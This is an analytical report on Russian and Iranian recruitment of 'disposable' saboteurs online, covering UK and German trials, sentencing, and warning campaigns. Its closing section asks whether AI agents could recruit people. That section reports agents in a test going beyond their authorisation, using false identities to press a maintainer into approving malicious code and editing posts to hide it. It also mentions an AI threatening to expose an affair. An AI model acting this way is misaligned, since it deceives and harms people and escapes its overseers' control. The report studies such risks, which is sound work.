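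Earl's guilty pleas and messages established that he knew he was working for Wagner, so nobody had to identify the person behind Privet Bot. The judge described Wagner as under the Russian leadership's direct control since June 2023. Other events suggested that the sponsor could act through people other than Earl's friends. The day after the Leyton fire, Earl told a contact about a warehouse in the Czech Republic that "they" wanted burned for 35,000. Ten days after the fire, someone set fire to a warehouse in Spain belonging to Meest, one of the two companies whose premises burned in Leyton, though the judge did not say who.

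Ashton Evans, the drug dealer who agreed a price for the Mayfair attack, was convicted of a different offence under the Terrorism Act 2000, having information about terrorist acts and failing to disclose it. Evans said he had only been stringing Earl along, but that was no defence to this charge. He received six years in custody, twice Reeves's sentence for agreeing to take Wagner's money.

### Terrorism without knowing it

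In England, the sponsor's purpose can also lengthen the sentence for an ordinary crime. Section 69 of the Sentencing Act 2020 makes a crime more serious if it has a terrorist connection, and section 69A, added by the 2023 Act, does the same if the foreign power condition applies.

Prosecutors relied on section 69A only against Earl, because the other four arson defendants had not known the fire's purpose. The prosecutors still asked Cheema-Grubb to find a terrorist connection for all five, and she did.

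She relied on the wording of the two sections. A crime has a terrorist connection if it "is, or takes place in the course of, an act of terrorism". The fire qualified because the people who commissioned it wanted to intimidate Ukraine's supporters for a political cause. Section 69A refers to a test of what the offender knew or should have known, but section 69 has no such test.

Her reading of the wording is convincing, since Parliament could have put the same knowledge test into both sections. The fairness argument is more evenly balanced. The extra harm in Leyton was fear among people who support Ukraine, and men who had never heard of the terrorist connection could not have expected to cause it. The judge partly allowed for this by treating the connection as evidence of greater harm and reducing its effect for those who did not know about it.

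It still mattered a great deal to the three who went to the warehouse, who must serve their full custodial terms for arson and comply with terrorism notification rules for 15 years. So in English law, a recruit's ignorance can protect him from being accused of working for a foreign power, but he can still receive a terrorism sentence.

### The Starmer fires as ordinary arson

Prosecutors did not argue to the jury that a state sponsor was behind the fires at properties linked to Keir Starmer. CPS's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026) lists only ordinary arson offences. According to the South China Morning Post, "El Money", who gave the orders, was never charged. Courthouse News reports that the judge called Lavrynovych, one of the convicted men, a "useful idiot" but could not say who was using him.

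Prosecutors would have struggled to use the 2023 Act. Police said they had no evidence of a state-backed threat, so prosecutors could not show that the fires were set for a foreign power, let alone that Lavrynovych should have realised it. A terrorist connection doesn't depend on what the recruit knew, but it still requires proof of the attack's purpose.

Charging recruits with an ordinary crime did little to reduce the possible punishment. Reckless arson that endangers life carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, compared with 14 years for assisting a foreign intelligence service.

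### Howard Phillips and the two "Russians"

In another British case, the supposed handlers worked for Britain. Howard Phillips, a former insolvency practitioner in his sixties, wrote to the embassies of Russia, China and Iran in March 2024 under a false name, offering useful information. British security services learned of the letters and contacted him. According to Cheema-Grubb's sentencing remarks at Winchester, someone told him in early April that he was dealing with Russians, and he then left a USB stick for them in London listing the services he could provide.

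On 26 April Phillips met "Dima" and "Sasha", undercover British officers posing as Russian intelligence officers, in a hotel room at London Bridge. He said he would work for money and mentioned a job he had applied for with the Border Force, which checks people and goods entering Britain. He then booked a hotel room and set up a phone for a supposed Russian visitor, and received £500 and later £1,000 in cash. He suggested saying "Mother" instead of "Moscow".

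He also volunteered private details about Grant Shapps, then the defence secretary, whom he had known socially. The details included a home phone number, directions for approaching the house discreetly and the airfield where Shapps kept a plane. The information about the plane was out of date. Police arrested him on 16 May.

Phillips told the jury he had known all along that the men were British. The jury did not believe him and convicted him under section 3. In November 2025 he received a seven-year sentence, the first for that offence alone.

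No foreign service received any help from Phillips, but the section 3 offence depends on what a person intends. The judge thought he had arguably committed it as soon as he posted the letters. His lawyer said there would have been no crime without the undercover officers. The judge was sure that without them Phillips would have gone on to work with real foreign agents, though this also depended on an embassy taking up his offer. She ignored the officers' true identity when assessing his culpability but made some allowance for it when assessing harm.

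The method works well against volunteers because an undercover officer can tell the suspect plainly that he is working for Russia and record the reply. Police could not have used it in the same way to convict the men who burned the warehouse in Leyton, because nobody told them about Russia until it was too late.

### Parcels with GPS trackers

German prosecutors in Stuttgart tried to prove that three Ukrainians had such knowledge and succeeded with only one. dpa's *Pakete mit GPS-Trackern* gives the fullest account. In March 2025 an acquaintance in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, asked a 30-year-old living in Switzerland to send two parcels of car parts to Ukraine, each with a GPS tracker inside. He gave the job to a 22-year-old in Konstanz, on the German side of the border, who ordered the parts and packed them with the trackers. The Ukrainian parcel company had no branch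 in Konstanz, so a 25-year-old in Cologne posted them.

Police arrested the three in May 2025, and their trial opened on 17 March 2026. They faced charges of conspiring to commit arson and acting as agents for sabotage (Arab News, *Germany starts trial over alleged Russian postal sabotage plot*, 2026). Prosecutors said that the trackers were meant to reveal the company's routes and procedures, and that the next parcels would contain devices that caught fire on the way. They asked for sentences ranging from two years and nine months to four years and three months (Muller, *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot*, 2026). The defence asked for acquittals for all three.

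On 18 August 2026 the court sentenced the 30-year-old to one year and three months for acting as an agent for the purpose of sabotage, and acquitted the other two. He did not have to go back to prison because he had already spent that long in custody before the verdict.

The judges were satisfied that a Russian state body, which they did not name, had initiated the shipments to look for targets. They concluded that the 30-year-old could recognise a Russian state body behind his acquaintance's request, because he understood that the trackers mattered more than the car parts, tried to avoid leaving traces of himself and expected payment. The two younger men received no money and knew little about the people behind the job. The court found no proof that they had even considered that they might be helping Russian intelligence scout for sabotage.

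That standard is hard for prosecutors to meet. British jurors could instead ask whether the men ought to have known, given the facts available to the men. The case against the 22-year-old, who hid trackers in boxes of car parts bound for a country at war, would have been stronger than the case against the man who posted the boxes. But the 22-year-old might still have suspected only smuggling or theft, so the British test would not necessarily have changed the result.

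The court also found no concrete plan to send incendiary parcels, and no solid evidence of one in the three men's messages, even in coded form. Simsek (2026) reports that the court convicted the 30-year-old of preparing arson attacks, but dpa's more detailed account contradicts this. *German court convicts Ukrainian man over parcel bomb plot tied to Russia* (Blasshofer and Reichert, 2026) quotes a court spokesman who said the sentence reflected how far the man's actions were from any actual sabotage.

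Martin Heising, who defended one of the acquitted men, said prosecutors had brought charges "on very thin ice", and that the trial could ruin his client's future in Ukraine. A trial may therefore harm an unwitting recruit even if the court believes him. In August, both the convicted man and the prosecutors could still appeal the judgment.

### How do the sentences compare?

In October 2025, a Munich court had given Dieter S. a much harsher sentence of six years for spying and planning sabotage (Silk and Connor, 2025, *Germany news*). Prosecutors said he gathered information on targets including a Bavarian oil refinery between October 2023 and April 2024. His two co-defendants received suspended sentences (The Insider, *Munich court convicts man of spying and plotting sabotage for Russia*). Dieter S. had not carried out an attack either, but he had scouted targets himself and, unlike the Stuttgart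 defendant, was in touch with a former militia commander.

| Defendant | What the court established about the sponsor | Main offence | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl, Leyton | Wagner, acting for Russia | Arson and preparing further attacks | 17 years, including 2 for cocaine |
| Jakeem Rose, Leyton | Wagner, though he did not know | Arson | 8 years, plus 10 months for a knife |
| Roman Lavrynovych, London | Unknown | Arson | 7 years |
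| Howard Phillips, Winchester | No foreign service took part | Assisting a foreign intelligence service | 7 years |
| Dieter S., Munich | Russian intelligence | Spying and planning sabotage | 6 years |
| Man aged 30, Stuttgart | An unnamed Russian state body | Acting as an agent for sabotage | 1 year 3 months |

Sentence lengths don't show how long people actually serve. Phillips becomes eligible for parole after three and a half years, half his sentence, while Rose must serve all eight years of his sentence for the arson. Phillips offered himself to Russia. Rose had no idea that Russia was involved, but he lit a fire five metres from a building containing flats. On this evidence, English courts punish danger to life more heavily than disloyalty.

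Courts nearer to Russia can be harsher. Denis Lukanenok received ten years in Latvia for a small hangar fire, preparing a second attack and helping to send film of other targets to Russia. Ukrainian courts have given 15 years for burning railway equipment. These figures are only a rough guide because the defendants had different criminal records and only some admitted guilt.

Youth helps some recruits more than others at sentencing. Only seven of the 42 recruited children whom Ukrainian courts had convicted by May 2025 went to prison. None of the Leyton defendants was under 18, but the judge considered each man's maturity. She reduced Reeves's sentence partly because doctors diagnosed him with autism after his arrest, and Evans's partly because he was 19. Earl, who was 20, got no substantial reduction for his age.

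### New German offences, and the missing handler

Germany has since made it a separate crime to commit an offence on the orders of a foreign state body. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), dated 20 March 2026, added section 87a to the criminal code. Anyone who intentionally commits a crime in Germany on such orders faces up to five years in prison or a fine. The same applies to whoever gave the order.

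Germany's older offence of anti-constitutional sabotage requires more than section 87a does. HRR-Strafrecht's *StB 60/25*, an unrelated case about explosions, quotes an arrest warrant that accuses the suspect of intentionally supporting efforts against the country's security. A recruit who wants €1,000 may have no such aim, but under section 87a following the order is enough.

The new offence applies only where no other law sets a heavier penalty, so it should make the most difference to minor crimes, such as blocking car exhausts with foam. It probably would not have changed the Stuttgart verdicts even if it had been in force at the time, because posting car parts with a tracker is not normally a crime in itself, and someone can hardly be following a state's order without knowing that it came from a state.

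The same law increases the penalty for knowingly spying, normally to between six months and ten years in prison. Less serious cases carry up to five years or a fine.

It also gives prosecutors more ways to charge a handler who stays abroad. The law's definition of terrorist crimes includes arson and attacks on public services if they could seriously harm a state and the aim is, for example, to seriously intimidate the population. Trying to persuade someone to commit such a crime is now an offence even if that person refuses. German law applies to the attempt wherever it takes place if the attack was meant to happen in Germany. If the recruiter was outside the EU, the justice ministry must authorise the prosecution.

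A recruiter who proposes burning fuel depots, as Privet Bot's recruiter did to an undercover reporter, could therefore be guilty before anyone lights a fire. Prosecutors would still have to identify who sent the messages and show that their purpose was terrorist. Even then, the suspect could probably avoid trial by staying in Russia, though he would risk arrest in any country willing to hand him over.

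## What has been tried to stop online recruitment, and does it work?

Because prosecutors can seldom reach a handler in Russia or Iran, governments also try to stop the recruiting itself. They can remove the advert, persuade people to refuse the job, block the payment or stop the recruit before the attack. Most of the visible effort has gone into persuasion. No government appears to have published a study comparing people who saw its warnings with similar people who did not, so there is no reliable estimate of how many people the warnings have kept from being recruited.

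### Removing the advert

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest obligations on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must manage the risks their services create, submit to audits and meet stricter transparency rules. Telegram reports 41 million such users, but experts cited by RUSI estimate about 75 million. RUSI wants regulators to audit Telegram's count. It also wants platforms to look for recruiting channels themselves and to promptly give police the IP addresses, device identifiers and linked cryptocurrency wallets of recruiters. RUSI gives no figures on how often Telegram does any of this now.

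In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires online services to deal with certain content that would be criminal offline, and the regulator Ofcom oversees how they comply. Talitha Rowland, a government official, told a UK Parliament committee that the Act links to offences such as foreign interference under the National Security Act 2023. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, says it has drafted a law on illegal online content, partly to stop recruiters from using the internet (SBU, 2026).

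Adverts that hide their purpose are a problem for all these laws. A moderator might recognise an offer to burn a tank, but the handler in the Starmer case advertised a "part time job" taking pictures of two buildings. Nothing in that advert was obviously illegal, and closing the jobs chat where it appeared would mostly have hurt people looking for honest work.

Recruiters can also return after a platform closes their accounts, because they need only a new username to post in the same chats again. A large channel like Grey Zone would take much longer to rebuild, so platforms probably disrupt recruitment more by removing large channels than by closing individual accounts. If Vot Tak's count of millions of concealed offers is even roughly right, platforms are not removing offers as fast as recruiters post them.

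AP's *Technology is driving an increase in online threats to the UK* (2026) quotes Vicki Evans, a senior national coordinator for counter-terrorism policing in Britain, who said in July 2026 that police need technology companies' help because "it's not something we can do alone". The British government plans to ban social media for under-16s, but police think this will not be enough (Fakti.bg's *Hostile countries recruit British teenagers for sabotage and espionage*). ICCT's data support the police view. Few of the recruits in the data were under 18, so even a ban that worked perfectly would have made little difference.

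### Warning people before they accept

| Campaign | Message | Audience | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, "Don't become a disposable agent!", from September 2025 | You will earn little, may not know who is paying, and risk prison | Social media users and the wider public | No figure given |
| Ukraine, "Burn the FSB-man" | Russian services want to use you, and you will be punished | Mainly teenagers, with a newer phase for the wider public | An online lesson for all schools, of which there are over 12,000 |
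| Israel, "Easy Money, Heavy Cost", from July 2025 | A small fee is not worth ruining your life or family | The wider public, through radio, websites and social media | No figure given |
| Britain, "Proxies partner pack", 2026 | The state that hired you will abandon you | People in contact with frontline services | No figure given |

The German campaign is run by the federal criminal police (BKA) and three intelligence services. Its goal is to get social media users to ignore recruiters and report them (BKA, 2025). Police warned that recruits are "used" and then "thrown away" (Espreso, *Berlin warns against "disposable agents" as Russia targets recruits online*, 2025).

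In May 2026 members of parliament from the AfD, a far-right opposition party, asked how well the campaign had worked. The German government replied in *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (2026) that it had attracted public attention and therefore achieved its goal. The police had announced a much harder goal. The government also refused to reveal the number of known recruitment attempts, even in classified form, and said federal prosecutors do not record whether a suspect is a disposable agent. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether fewer people are accepting offers.

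Many recruits will probably never see the German warnings. About half of the people in ICCT's dataset did not live in the country they attacked, and someone hired in Moldova to burn a warehouse in Germany is unlikely to have seen a BKA post.

Ukraine's campaign includes a Telegram chatbot for reporting recruiters. The SBU (SSU in English) chose Telegram because Russian recruiters use it most. According to SSU's *Burn the FSB-man*, users can enter the recruiter's nickname or phone number, the app he used and the target he proposed. Officers also give lectures in schools in every region. The world boxing champion Oleksandr Usyk opened the nationwide online lesson and advised teenagers to tell their parents and teachers about recruitment offers (SSU). The SBU and police have publicly rewarded teenagers who did so, including four from the Dnipropetrovsk and Cherkasy regions (SSU).

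The advice to report recruiters to the SBU is less effective when the recruiters pose as the SBU. SSU (2026) describes Russian officers who contact Ukrainians while posing as SBU or police officers and pressure them into arson and other attacks. Someone who believes the caller would see no reason to report him. *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* (SSU, 2026), the campaign's latest phase, therefore warns that recruiters may pose as employers, volunteers or law enforcement officers, or use dating sites.

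Israel's advertising campaign against spying for Iran started a month after the two countries' 12-day war in 2025. One of its two videos shows a father eating with his family, and a caption asks whether 5,000 shekels, about $1,490, is worth ruining it (Cyprus Mail, *National advertising blitz urges Israelis not to spy for Iran*, 2025). The Shin Bet chose a message about money because it thinks recruits act "most often out of greed" (The Forward, *Israel is so concerned about homegrown Iranian spies*).

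The British Home Office's *Proxies partner pack* is for people who work with those at risk of recruitment. The ministry asks them to include its warnings in conversations they already have, and quotes the head of MI5: "If you are a proxy, you are disposable." These conversations could reach recruits who never see an advert. Ugnius Asmena, who waited in the car during the Leyton fire, was effectively homeless and got the job through an acquaintance, so a support worker might have had a better chance of warning him than a post on Telegram.

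British police have also advised parents and teachers to "be inquisitive" and "seek help" if they are worried about a child (BBC's *Children at risk of being recruited by hostile states, police warn*). Counter Terrorism Policing, MI5 and the National Crime Agency issued a separate holiday warning to parents about online offenders in general, not just those working for states.

### Could the warnings do harm?

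Warnings tell people that the work exists, and some may go looking for it. The Israeli advert carries the most risk of this because its caption mentions a sum of money. Most recruits earned far less, so a viewer who needs money might conclude that Iran pays better than it does. The German and British messages are safer because they give people reasons to distrust the offer.

A campaign's defenders can reply that the offers are already everywhere. The Shin Bet has also warned that some Israelis contact Iranian handlers themselves to ask for paid work, according to Hidabroot's *Shin Bet Issues Rare Warning After Iran Recruits Israelis Inside Israel*. These people may have learned from news reports of arrests that Iran pays. It is unknown whether warnings increase the number of volunteers, but a campaign can easily avoid the risk by not mentioning how much handlers pay.

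The other objection is that warnings may make refugees look like suspects. RUSI recommends aiming campaigns at recent migrants, diaspora communities and teenagers, the groups recruiters exploit most. It also warns that treating sabotage as the work of individual Ukrainians could weaken support for Kyiv, which is one of Russia's aims. Following both pieces of advice at once is hard. When the AfD asked which states were the focus of concern, the German government replied that young men of Eastern European background were very often recruited. That may be accurate, but it describes people to suspect without helping the public recognise a recruiter.

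The Home Office avoids this by listing debt, contact with criminal networks and access to sensitive information as risks, rather than nationality. The SBU likewise says that potential attackers are most often people with debts or addictions, including gambling. A campaign can still reach refugees in their own language and through their own chats, where most of their neighbours will not see the warning.

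### Recruits who have already accepted

The campaigns contain much less advice for people who have already done a first task. The German announcement and the British pack encourage reporting and stress the risk of prison, but neither promises leniency to a recruit who comes forward. The SBU says it is best to report a recruitment attempt before committing a crime. A teenager who has already painted a wall for $20 may conclude that it is too late to report, especially if the handler threatens his family.

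An amnesty could help police, because a recruit who has done one small job can identify a handler who is still active and perhaps the next target. But formal leniency might tempt others to do a paid job and then report it to escape punishment, and a handler could send false informants. Governments could limit this abuse by offering amnesty only to people who come forward before anyone's life is in danger. The published campaign figures cover reports and arrests but not recruits who turned themselves in, so there is no way to tell whether even informal leniency brings people forward.

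RUSI suggests rewards for people who report recruitment attempts or suspicious offers of money. Rewards might also attract invented reports, which investigators would have to spend time on.

### Screening the payment

Handlers usually pay in cryptocurrency, and RUSI thinks the best place to intervene is where recruits exchange it for cash. It wants authorities to enforce identity checks at small exchanges and cash desks, and to make the desks use wallet addresses that are fixed or that investigators can audit. It also recommends monitoring adverts in several languages and speeding up the procedures for freezing wallets across borders.

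These proposals are hard to carry out because investigators have to visit each desk to find out which wallet it uses, and the operator can change the address with a few clicks. Poland reportedly has more than 200 desks, and one participant in RUSI's workshop knew of 15 on a single street in Toronto.

An identity check would probably not have stopped Laken Pavan either. The desk would have learned his name, but many ordinary customers exchange sums as small as his. Such payments are hard to find by screening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of a million transfers go to saboteurs, and a filter flags 90 of them but also one percent of the innocent transfers. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged transfer in 110 would be a sabotage payment.

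Investigators do better when they have already identified a suspicious wallet, such as the one that paid three saboteurs in the GRU case. But RUSI says authorities typically identify handlers' wallets only after arrests.

Payment screening can also come too late, because handlers usually pay after they receive proof of completion. It might catch recruits who earn small sums for putting up posters before they move on to arson. But it cannot detect payments that handlers promise and never make, so it would not have stopped the Starmer fires.

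### Stopping the act

Germany requires security vetting for people in sensitive jobs at vital facilities, and operators of critical infrastructure must assess risks, including sabotage. Vetting is meant to catch insiders, but an arsonist hired on Telegram usually has no job at the target, so guards, fences and alert passers-by matter more. After the railway explosion of November 2025, Poland announced an app for reporting suspicious activity.

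Ukraine publishes the most detailed figures on prevention. The SBU says it stopped 262 acts of sabotage or terrorism during preparation in 2025, 164 of them involving homemade bombs. In one case, it says, a woman planned to leave two bombs in a café in central Kyiv for Russian officers to set off remotely during the evening rush hour. These results come from surveillance, informants and detective work as well as public reports, and the SBU does not say how many cases began with its chatbot.

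### What do the numbers show?

The SBU's chatbot for reporting Russian recruitment attempts received about 50 reports in its first days (dev.ua's *Fifty appeals were received by the SBU in a few days*). It had received more than 5,000 by April 2025 (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025)) and more than 18,000 by February 2026 (LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026)), an average of about 1,300 a month between those two dates.

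The chatbot reports are the best evidence that a campaign has changed what people do, since nobody could have made them before the chatbot existed. They also give investigators recruiters' nicknames and phone numbers. But someone who reports a recruiter may never have been tempted, and several people may report the same account. The number of reports will also rise if Russia contacts more people. A separate police count is much smaller, at just over 130 reports from children and parents since 2024 (Ukrinform's *Police receive over 130 reports of Russian intel attempting to recruit minors*).

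Attacks in Ukraine kept rising while the campaign ran. The SBU recorded 870 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2025, almost a third more than in 2024. This doesn't prove that the campaign failed. If Russia made twice as many offers in 2025, each was about a third less likely to lead to an attack, but if it made the same number, each was about a third more likely to. The SBU would need to know the total number of offers to tell, and it sees only those that people report or that it finds on suspects' phones.

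The share of attacks that the authorities prevented has not clearly improved. It was about 30 percent in 2025 and about 28 percent in the part of 2026 covered by the SBU's latest campaign announcement, when the SBU and police prevented 84 out of just over 300. Both percentages assume that the totals include prevented attacks.

The figures on teenagers, the audience for the school lessons, are mixed. Child recruitment cases have fallen in Kharkiv, but the SBU has kept detaining minors across Ukraine at a fairly steady pace.

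Israel's figures are no easier to interpret. In the year before the campaign, the Shin Bet uncovered more than 25 cases, which led to over 35 indictments (The Jerusalem Post). Prosecutors indicted about as many people in 2025 as in 2024, while the Shin Bet reported a steep rise in Iranian attempts. Successful deterrence could explain this, but so could the Shin Bet catching a smaller share of recruits. There is even less evidence from Britain. The Home Office asks its partners to email feedback on what works, which may improve the pack but cannot show whether fewer people accept offers.

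Ukraine could have tested its school programme by first giving the lessons in randomly chosen districts and comparing recruitment cases there with those in districts still waiting. That comparison became impossible once it had offered the lesson to every school. Germany, Israel and Britain could still show new versions of their warnings to randomly chosen groups of social media users and compare how many in each group report a recruiter. The number of reports would be a poor measure of how many people refuse recruitment, but the test would at least separate a warning's effect from changes in how many offers Russia or Iran makes.

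## Is this the closest precedent for people recruited and directed by an AI?

Public campaigns warn that a foreign intelligence officer may be behind an offer of easy money. Recruits can seldom check this, because they see only a username and a chat. If they cannot tell an intelligence officer from a patriotic hacker, they may not be able to tell a person from software either. The cases since 2022 might therefore show what would happen if an AI system recruited, directed and paid people.

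The argument for this precedent is that little of a handler's work requires a person. Handlers can recruit by message without checking who is replying, start with small jobs, and accept video as proof. They usually pay in cryptocurrency. An expert quoted in RUSI's *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026) says that a handler need not be "in even the same time zone" as the agents.

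Some recruits are wrong about which country they work for. An SBU adviser, Olena Semykina, described a military pensioner recruited by Russia who was sure he was working for Ukraine, according to LB.ua. Mistaking one country's service for another's is different from mistaking software for a person, but his case shows how little a recruit can verify.

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as sending messages or spending money with little supervision. A state or gang could tell an AI agent to recruit people, and the AI would then replace the handler, but there would still be a sponsor. An AI agent could also hire people without being asked, for example as an unforeseen way of completing another task. It would then have no sponsor to protect it, and the recent cases would be a much weaker guide.

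### Who has made the argument?

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the most detailed argument that an AI could direct human accomplices. He argues that an AI agent could split a crime into errands that are each legal and hire a different person for each through a freelance site. English law calls someone who unknowingly carries out part of another person's crime an "innocent agent". In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, she gave it to their child, and the court convicted only the man of murder.

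An AI cannot stand trial. If a user asks an AI for something legal and the AI commits a crime to achieve it, Krook thinks nobody may be liable. The user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the people the AI hired may not have known about it. He proposes holding users and hired workers liable for commonly known risks even without proof of intent.

The Leyton and Starmer cases suggest that the gap is narrower for serious violence. Courts convicted the men who set the fires even though whoever gave the orders had not been caught, and they could do the same if the orders had come from software. But prosecutors would struggle to use Britain's National Security Act against someone hired by an AI acting alone, because most of its main offences require a link to a foreign power or its intelligence service.

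Others have made parts of the comparison. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) borrows ideas from counterintelligence, but it treats an AI model working inside a government agency as a possible traitor, which puts the AI in the position of the recruit rather than the handler. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, says AI agents can help with every phase of recruiting human sources. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci, a former CIA officer, compares persuasive AI to "a living, breathing case officer", but he is writing about propaganda, not hired saboteurs.

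MI5's Ken McCallum said in October 2025 that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, but said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" (The Independent). He spoke of future systems that might escape human control. His examples of how states already use AI included manipulating elections and improving cyberattacks, according to Insurance Journal, but not recruitment.

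Few writers seem to have directly compared AI agents with Russia's Telegram handlers, so most of the evidence for the comparison comes from tests and marketplaces unrelated to spying.

### Finding people and giving them tasks

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical jobs, launched in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The platform says more than 776,000 people have signed up (JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026)).

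*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, about a third, through channels meant for programs. This does not prove that an AI decided to post them, since a person can use the same channels. But some accounts posted tasks a minute or less apart, which suggests automation.

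One agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. An account named "Claude" offered $10 for a photograph of a glacier with its GPS position. Another task, which a person may have posted, was to find and contact a named individual in San Francisco. The median pay was $25 a worker, and the median task attracted 29 applicants.

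The tasks resemble the first errands that Iranian handlers gave recruits in Israel. The workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every one that came through the software channels.

This is good evidence that software can hand out errands and that plenty of people will apply for them, but weak evidence that it can hire arsonists, because most of the tasks were legal and the site's users knew it existed for AI agents. The site's operator can also screen what it publishes, although Mehta and Deshkumar found no such screening. They tested seven simple rules that flagged 52 tasks, 51 of which they judged abusive, but they admit that more careful posters could avoid the rules.

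### Persuading them

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In their experiments, people in Britain rated a political proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again.

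The AI moved opinions more than any group of humans did. On a 100-point scale, it moved them 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

Another experiment tested whether the AI could get people to give up money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with the AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p, compared with a conversation about something else.

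The AI's advantage came from writing more. It sent almost 300 words at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. But it was still as good as some of the best debaters in the world, and few handlers are likely to be that persuasive.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This would hardly matter to a handler who wants an arson attack carried out within a week. It might matter more in a case like Lavrynovych's, which took seven months, except that El Money kept writing to him throughout.

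The study is less informative about persuading people to commit crimes, because its participants had signed up for paid research and nobody asked them to break the law. The AI won arguments by making many factual claims, true or not, whereas recruits usually want money. Handlers also look for personal weaknesses such as debt, and the studies reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) have conflicting results on how much more persuasive an AI becomes when it tailors its messages to the individual.

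SCSP argues that algorithms cannot replicate the empathy and trust that espionage requires. Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because people in their study rated an AI as more empathetic than human fundraisers. SCSP's argument is stronger for a source like the Pentagon officer whom Dickson Yeo cultivated in person than for saboteurs hired on Telegram, who have often worked for people they had little reason to trust.

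### Checking the work and paying for it

Some software on RentAHuman seems to collect proof of completion without anyone reading it. A system called GroundAssist posted seven tasks that required workers to phone an organisation and enter what they learned on a web page, where a program could process the answers. In the example that Mehta and Deshkumar give, the organisation was a public library.

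Judging film of a fire is harder than reading a form. But human handlers sometimes misjudge it, as Mohammed Taha's staged attack showed, so software would not have to be very good at this to match them.

Software can also handle the money. RentAHuman says on its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator that AI agents hire workers and spend money in live trials, including one at a laundromat managed by AI. The site holds payments until a task is complete, which in theory protects workers better than a promise of payment on Telegram.

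Some workers were never paid. The Ars Technica reporter worked for two days and earned nothing. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. People had filled at most 2.5 percent of the roughly 12,000 places on offer. Some workers may therefore be doing the job as part of their application without pay, as some of Russia's saboteurs have. The posters who didn't pay may have been human, though.

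Krook points out that a user has to give an AI agent a login or card details before it can hire anyone. None of these examples shows an AI raising its own money to pay people.

### Agents that nobody told to deceive

The closest known case of an AI agent trying, on its own initiative, to use a stranger for a harmful purpose happened during a test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity exercise that researchers ran 122 times with several AI models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

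In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

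Like "Anna" in Vilnius, the maintainer was supposed to help without knowing what the help was for, and became suspicious. The agent did not offer money or ask anyone to knowingly commit a crime, so it was trying to trick someone into helping rather than hire an accomplice.

AISI advises caution because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters against cyberattacks. Some instructions also wrongly made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, and it is unclear when the agent understood that the people were real. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and in some runs agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to finish the task properly.

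Krook mentions other cases in which an AI put pressure on someone. An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, and in an experiment, an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. Handlers also threaten recruits who hesitate, but an experiment is much weaker evidence than a real case.

### Do states already automate the conversation?

There is little good evidence that AIs recruit and direct these agents. Reports of recruiting "chatbots", such as the claim about Wagner and Dylan Earl, are weak evidence because a person may be writing the messages.

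A Russian case has the same problem. Mail.ru's *СК: Сотрудники СБУ притворялись девушками в «Дайвинчике», вербуя подростков* reports that, according to Russian investigators, Ukraine recruited schoolchildren through a "chatbot" on Telegram. The chatbot was a dating service. The investigators say SBU officers pretended to be girls there, and supposed policemen then threatened the boys with prosecution unless they committed arson or sabotage.

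Officials on both sides say AI helps with other parts of recruitment. In April 2026, FSB head Alexander Bortnikov accused Ukraine of using AI to find people with radical views who would break the law for money (Vedomosti's *Бортников заявил о вербовке молодежи Киевом в радикальные движения* (2026)). He offered no evidence in the reported remarks. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation says Russian recruiters sent AI-generated photographs of young women to a soldier in the Donetsk region, according to LB.ua.

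In another case, a Russian handler sent a 69-year-old man from Kharkiv AI-generated images that made a Ukrainian commander look like a Russian collaborator. LBC's *Inside Russia’s growing army of ‘disposable’ civilian agents recruited on Telegram* reports that the man then tried to shoot the commander, but the pistol did not fire. The AI produced the false evidence, but a person apparently chose the target and arranged the weapon.

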